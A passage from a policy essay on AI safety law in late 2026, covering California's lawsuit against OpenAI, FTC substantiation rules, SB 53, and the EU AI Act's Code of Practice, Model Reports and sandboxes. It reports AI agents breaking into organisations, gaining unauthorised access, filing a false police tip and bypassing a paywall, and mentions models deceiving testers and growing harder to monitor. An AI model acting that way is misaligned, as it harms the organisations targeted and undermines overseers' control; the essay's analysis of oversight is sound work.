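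Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide this kind of detail. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, as reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If that is accurate, the state had much less information than METR, which could question Anthropic about the basis for its claims. But METR reviewed Anthropic's argument with the company's consent, whereas anything OpenAI gave Bonta could be used in a case against it.

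OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes "misalignment" seriously and will continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The claim that OpenAI is not alone has some support, and BP's lawyers made a similar argument in the Texas City dispute. A separate lawsuit brought by four advocacy groups the same month cites news reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to police in Philadelphia, and that another got past a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. Such incidents may make OpenAI look less unusual, but they do not answer the charge that it misdescribed its own testing.

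The two sides also describe the cause differently. The term "misalignment" places it in the model, which pursued something its developer did not intend. Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. A safety engineer could accept both explanations, because a model's unwanted behaviour is a hazard and weak containment is a failure to control it. In court, however, the choice between them affects who is responsible and what the judge should order.

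### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can examine some of the same statements. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards.

The FTC has long held that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they make them. Under its 1984 policy on substantiation, the agency can challenge a claim without proving it false if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. What counts as adequate depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do, how much better evidence would cost, and what experts in the field think is reasonable. A company that refers to a particular kind of evidence must have at least that evidence.

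Suppose the company that makes model M advertises that "independent tests show our filters stop dangerous requests". It would need independent tests that support the claim, not just a handful of informal trials by its own staff. Finding a year later that the filters work well would not show that the company had a reasonable basis for the claim when it made it. METR's agreement with Anthropic's "very low" rating raised the same question of timing.

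This is fairly close to the presumption behind a safety case. The rule is harder to apply to frontier models than to most products, because experts have not agreed on how much evidence an evaluation provides. It is also unclear how far the FTC would treat a technical risk report as advertising. The FTC could more easily challenge a sales page that quotes the report.

State officials have made related arguments about products already on sale. Barmann notes that Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June, arguing that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

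### Clearer documents or shorter ones

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives companies a good reason to write their safety frameworks more precisely. A lawyer who had followed it would want every trigger to make clear whether one condition is enough or several must occur together. Outsiders could then check whether a safeguard was required without asking the company what it meant.

But lawyers can also make a promise safer by making it weaker. Compare three descriptions of the same tests:

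- "We test models in secure environments." This is broad, and one escape could make it misleading.
- "We aim to use testing environments designed to limit internet access." This is much harder to break, but tells the reader very little.
- "Agents in cyber tests have no internet connection, and a person reviews every alert within an hour." This is the most useful to an engineer and the easiest for a prosecutor to test.

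A company facing liability has reason to abandon the first description, but it may choose the second over the third. The third also costs more, because the company has to do what that description says every time.

A company can avoid some of the risk by writing less. In a discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one participant argued that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 limits this by requiring them to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. But they have more freedom over interviews, blog posts and research papers, and a summary can leave out most of the doubts in the full assessment.

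The advocacy groups' lawsuit gives companies another reason for caution. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Much of its opening consists of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go very badly and a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

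The plaintiffs accept these warnings, writing that "Defendants are not wrong", and ask the court to stop the companies. Bonta's deception claim instead faults OpenAI for being too reassuring. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that calling a model either safe or dangerous is risky. A company can answer Bonta's charge by making its assurances match its conduct, but greater accuracy would not have kept Amodei's estimate out of the advocacy groups' complaint.

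Other laws push companies to disclose risks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about material risks. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic's filing of 10 November, which warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Leaving out this warning could have exposed Anthropic to claims from investors, but including it allowed the plaintiffs to quote it two days later.

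We have little evidence yet about which effect is stronger. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published seven months after SB 53 took effect, contained a lot of alarming information, so the law had not stopped that company from disclosing it. But the report came out before the November lawsuits. Researchers could compare system cards from before and after these events, counting specific commitments, numerical estimates and admitted failures. They would have to allow for changes in the models, since honest authors would have more to admit about a more dangerous model.

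SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A researcher can therefore write down a weakness in a safeguard without revealing it to attackers. But the Attorney General could still subpoena the full version, so redaction does little to reassure an author worried about being sued.

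This matters because California adopted the law partly to learn more about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main decisions California still faces. It also recommends that the state strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

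Their approach would make the state less dependent on what a company chooses to publish, but someone would still have to understand the evidence. Several contributors have since moved to AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and to government, including California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' summaries of risks from internal use. This may help companies and government understand each other, but it also gives outsiders a reason to ask how independent the checking will be.

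Ziosi and her co-authors note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law, signed in December 2025, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Officials learn of incidents sooner under a short deadline, but engineers may still be working out what happened when the report is due. If a company can later face a deception claim over a mistaken first report, its lawyers will want that report to contain as little as possible.

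Legislators could address this by protecting prompt, honest reports while penalising companies that hide incidents or fail to fix their causes. Sujan and colleagues suggested something similar for hospitals that disclose their risks. SB 53's good-faith exemption offers some of this protection, but only against claims under the law's own ban on misleading statements. Bonta's lawsuit shows that a prosecutor can sue over safety statements under a different law that has no such exemption, so a developer's lawyer cannot rely on the exemption when deciding how much a researcher may write.

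## The European Union's model report and regulatory sandboxes

California lets developers decide what their safety frameworks contain, then requires them to follow those frameworks. The European Union also leaves much to developers, but it has published detailed instructions for arguing that an advanced model's risks are acceptable, and a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, reads the argument. For AI systems more generally, EU countries are setting up supervised test programmes called regulatory sandboxes.

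### From a legal duty to a report

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced abilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and can spread as other companies build on the model. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify how much risk may remain.

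The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to explain how developers can comply with the act. The Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as voluntary and lists its signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must show their compliance in another way.

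The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Code creates no new legal obligations. But the European Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. A signatory's lawyers therefore have to read the Code almost as carefully as the act.

| Text | Who writes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | EU legislators | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risk |
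| Code of Practice | Independent experts | The steps to follow and what to report |
| Safety and Security Framework | The developer | How to decide whether a risk is acceptable |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The developer | Why one model's risks are acceptable |

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official English text of the relevant chapter. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable", but they choose the criteria themselves. For each risk, the developer normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case, for example, its tests did not draw out the model's full ability.

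The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster. A developer could propose any of the very different limits that AI researchers have suggested, or no number at all, as long as it justified the choice.

### What "state of the art" came to mean

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Nine people led the work on the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

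The experts worked for nine months and produced three drafts before the final text, which missed its planned date of May 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft with what leading AI companies had already published about their practices. That draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final text has ten. The duties did not necessarily become lighter, because the drafters could have merged some commitments.

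The term "state of the art" shows how the drafters turned legal language into something that researchers could apply. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with methods that reflect the state of the art, but the AI Act does not define the term. The Code's glossary relates it to two others:

- "Best practice" is whatever developers of these models accept as the best methods at the time.
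- "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and "goes beyond best practice".
- "Appropriate" measures are those suitable and necessary for dealing with the risk, whether they are best practice, state of the art or newer still.

Under the Code, evaluations must be at least state of the art. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the Code says will often mean the same standard, unless a developer can "conclusively" rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

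This wording meant that the technical experts did not have to name particular tests, which could have been out of date within a year. The lawyers kept a term from the act itself, so they could present the Code as explaining an existing duty rather than adding one. They also got a duty that becomes stricter as research advances, without new legislation.

This differs sharply from British practice, in which inspectors should not enforce a standard that only a few firms have adopted. Suppose most developers' filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, and one laboratory publishes a method that stops 99.9%. Of 10,000 such requests a year, the ordinary filters would let through 100 and the new ones 10. A British inspector might accept the ordinary filters as good practice, but the AI Office could ask the company that makes model M why it had not adopted the new ones.

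Developers determine what counts as best practice by accepting it. The chairs of the drafting groups expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, so a small group of competitors could keep the accepted standard low. As a partial safeguard, signatories must record why they chose a particular method and give the AI Office their reasons if it asks.

### What a Model Report contains

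A signatory must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report has to include:

- a description of the model, including how the developer trained it, how people are likely to use it and how it should behave
- a "detailed justification" for why its systemic risks are acceptable, the conditions under which this would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer decided to proceed
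- the results of the risk assessment, including all relevant evaluation results and how the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities
- the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, and plans for developing the model over the next six months
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for not using outside evaluators
- any developments that change the wider risks, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read

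The justification makes this document close to a safety case, though some parts correspond better than others.

| Part of a safety case | In the Model Report | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model's systemic risks are acceptable | The developer chooses the criteria, and smaller harms fall outside the claim |
| Argument | The justification, including safety margins | The Code prescribes no structure for linking it to the evidence |
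| Evidence | Evaluations, safeguards and outside reports | The Code describes this part in the most detail |
| Scope | Model versions, expected uses and conditions that would undo the justification | A general-purpose model has many more uses than an aircraft or a reactor |
| Acceptance of residual risk | How the developer decided to proceed | In British defence, the contractor who writes the safety case cannot accept the risk |

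The list of conditions improves on many safety arguments. In the diagram for model M, the company assumed that no outsider could obtain the weights. In a Model Report, it would have to name theft as a condition that would undo its justification, and update the report if it happened. A serious incident or a material change in the model's abilities also requires an update. For its most capable models, a developer must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

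The developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. If a model tried to deceive its testers in 1% of runs, five random examples would have only about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office would need about 300 examples for a 95% chance, and it can ask for more than five. The developer must also include any individual run that matters to understanding a risk, but it decides which runs those are.

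The Code also allows developers to describe risk in words. Its examples include a score of "moderate" and the combination "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The Code does not require developers to put a number beside such words, although this was the remedy that worked best in Budescu's experiments.

### A report that the regulator does not approve

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the release. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, with the reasons for proceeding but not the detailed results of the risk assessment. The AI Office could therefore have the argument without most of the evidence for three weeks while the public is using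 the model.

The AI Office gets the full text of a company's model report, except for anything that national security laws require the company to remove. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also addresses a problem that affected the Nimrod's safety case, in which each organisation could assume that another was doing the checking. Signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate. In the arrangement the Code recommends for large companies, the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. A company that adopts the whole arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement, which gives its lawyers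 some certainty.

Even the Code's provisions on allocating responsibility for risk needed further explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets them as a lawyer would, from their ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It then compares the requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. This usefully combines legal and safety knowledge, but it came out more than a year after the Code.

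### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

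Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the regulator's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the recipients. A company that does not answer can receive a second, stricter request, and then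 a fine if it still does not reply.

In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests about AI agents breaking into other organisations. One incident was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office reportedly sent the requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It can therefore ask for more when a company's argument is inadequate, though in these cases it did so after the harm.

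Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Hugging Face attack involved experimental models, and the Code requires a Model Report only when a developer puts a model on the market, so a developer may not yet have written one for the model that causes the most trouble in testing. But in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the act can apply to models that a company never releases. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future.

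Where the Code does apply, its rules for reporting incidents suit engineers fairly well. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The signatory may leave gaps in the report if it points them out, and can fill them in later. The Code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should encourage signatories to be candid with the AI Office, but it would not stop a prosecutor in California from using the same facts.

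In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin that month.

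The number of Model Reports the AI Office has received does not appear to be public, and neither does its opinion of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever found a developer's justification too weak. Uuk describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the amount of computation used in training.

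That would take more people. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In 2025, the experts who led work on the safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the office to pay technical specialists much more and recruit them faster.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to information is not enough, because developers still decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible while leaving them to developers. The Code already requires signatories to keep track of their "key decisions" and explain them to the AI Office on request. Her proposal would most help outside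 readers, who cannot make such a request, and anyone comparing two developers.

### 99% accuracy in a regulatory sandbox

Frontier developers employ many people who can design an evaluation, and the AI Office has technical staff who can read the results. Smaller developers and national authorities often lack such staff. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, in which an authority advises and supervises a developer while it develops or tests a system.

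*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) examines how people in these sandboxes could understand one another. The researchers, from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, drew on their own work assessing AI systems for companies and found that most developers struggled to turn legal duties into tests. Developers did not know which test suited their product, where to find it, how to run it or what the result meant. Specialist testers could help, but they had to collect tests from many sources and connect them by hand for each new product.

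The authorities understood the law but, depending on the country, had "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment". Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing quotations or individual cases, so readers cannot check how common each problem was.

The paper's example is a system that detects objects with 99% accuracy. This might be good enough for a security camera that sends alerts, but "wholly unacceptable" for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car. If a law requires "appropriate" accuracy, developers can't work out from it which figure to aim for, and testers can't judge whether a figure is appropriate without knowing how the system will be used.

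The accuracy figure can also mislead when few of the test images contain a person. If only 100 of 10,000 images do, a system that never reports a person would be right about the other 9,900 and so would be 99% accurate. An official would need to ask how many people the system missed, but someone without technical training may not know to ask that.

### A tool that still needs a real trial

Landa-Oregi and colleagues built an open-source tool for developers, testers and authorities to use together. They call it a boundary negotiating artifact, Lee's term for something that helps groups settle a meaning they do not yet share. A developer first describes the system, its purpose and its intended users. The tool then helps people turn a legal requirement into a measurement and choose a suitable test or checklist from its catalogue. It runs the tests and shows the results on a shared dashboard,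 where everyone can comment. Finally, it generates a report, and a tamper-proof log records what people tested and changed.

The researchers revised the design twice after presenting it at events. Ten people discussed the first concept, and only those with technical backgrounds really understood it. The team then showed a working demonstration to 40 people at a festival in Cannes and 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. These audiences still found it too technical, so the team added the description form and simple checklists for systems that do not need technical tests. About 70 people saw the third version, and the researchers report that both technical and non-technical users liked it.

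Liking a demonstration is weak evidence that a tool improves understanding, and so is practitioners' testimony that safety cases helped them communicate. Landa-Oregi and colleagues describe their framework as a design proposal and have not yet studied people using the tool in a working sandbox. If the tool makes some tests much easier to run than others, developers may choose those tests for convenience, and an automatically generated report could make a poor choice look thorough.

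The researchers conclude that the main difficulty in sandboxes is interpreting information rather than obtaining it. This is plausible for a small company that has asked a regulator for help and wants to explain its product. It fits the AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since the regulator has had to ask repeatedly for basic facts and an honest answer could lead to a fine. A shared dashboard would not remove this reason to withhold information.

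A trial in a real sandbox could still test the tool's more modest purpose. Researchers could give officials the results for two systems with the same 99% accuracy, one of which misses far more people than the other. They could then compare how many officials notice the difference with the tool and how many with an ordinary written report.
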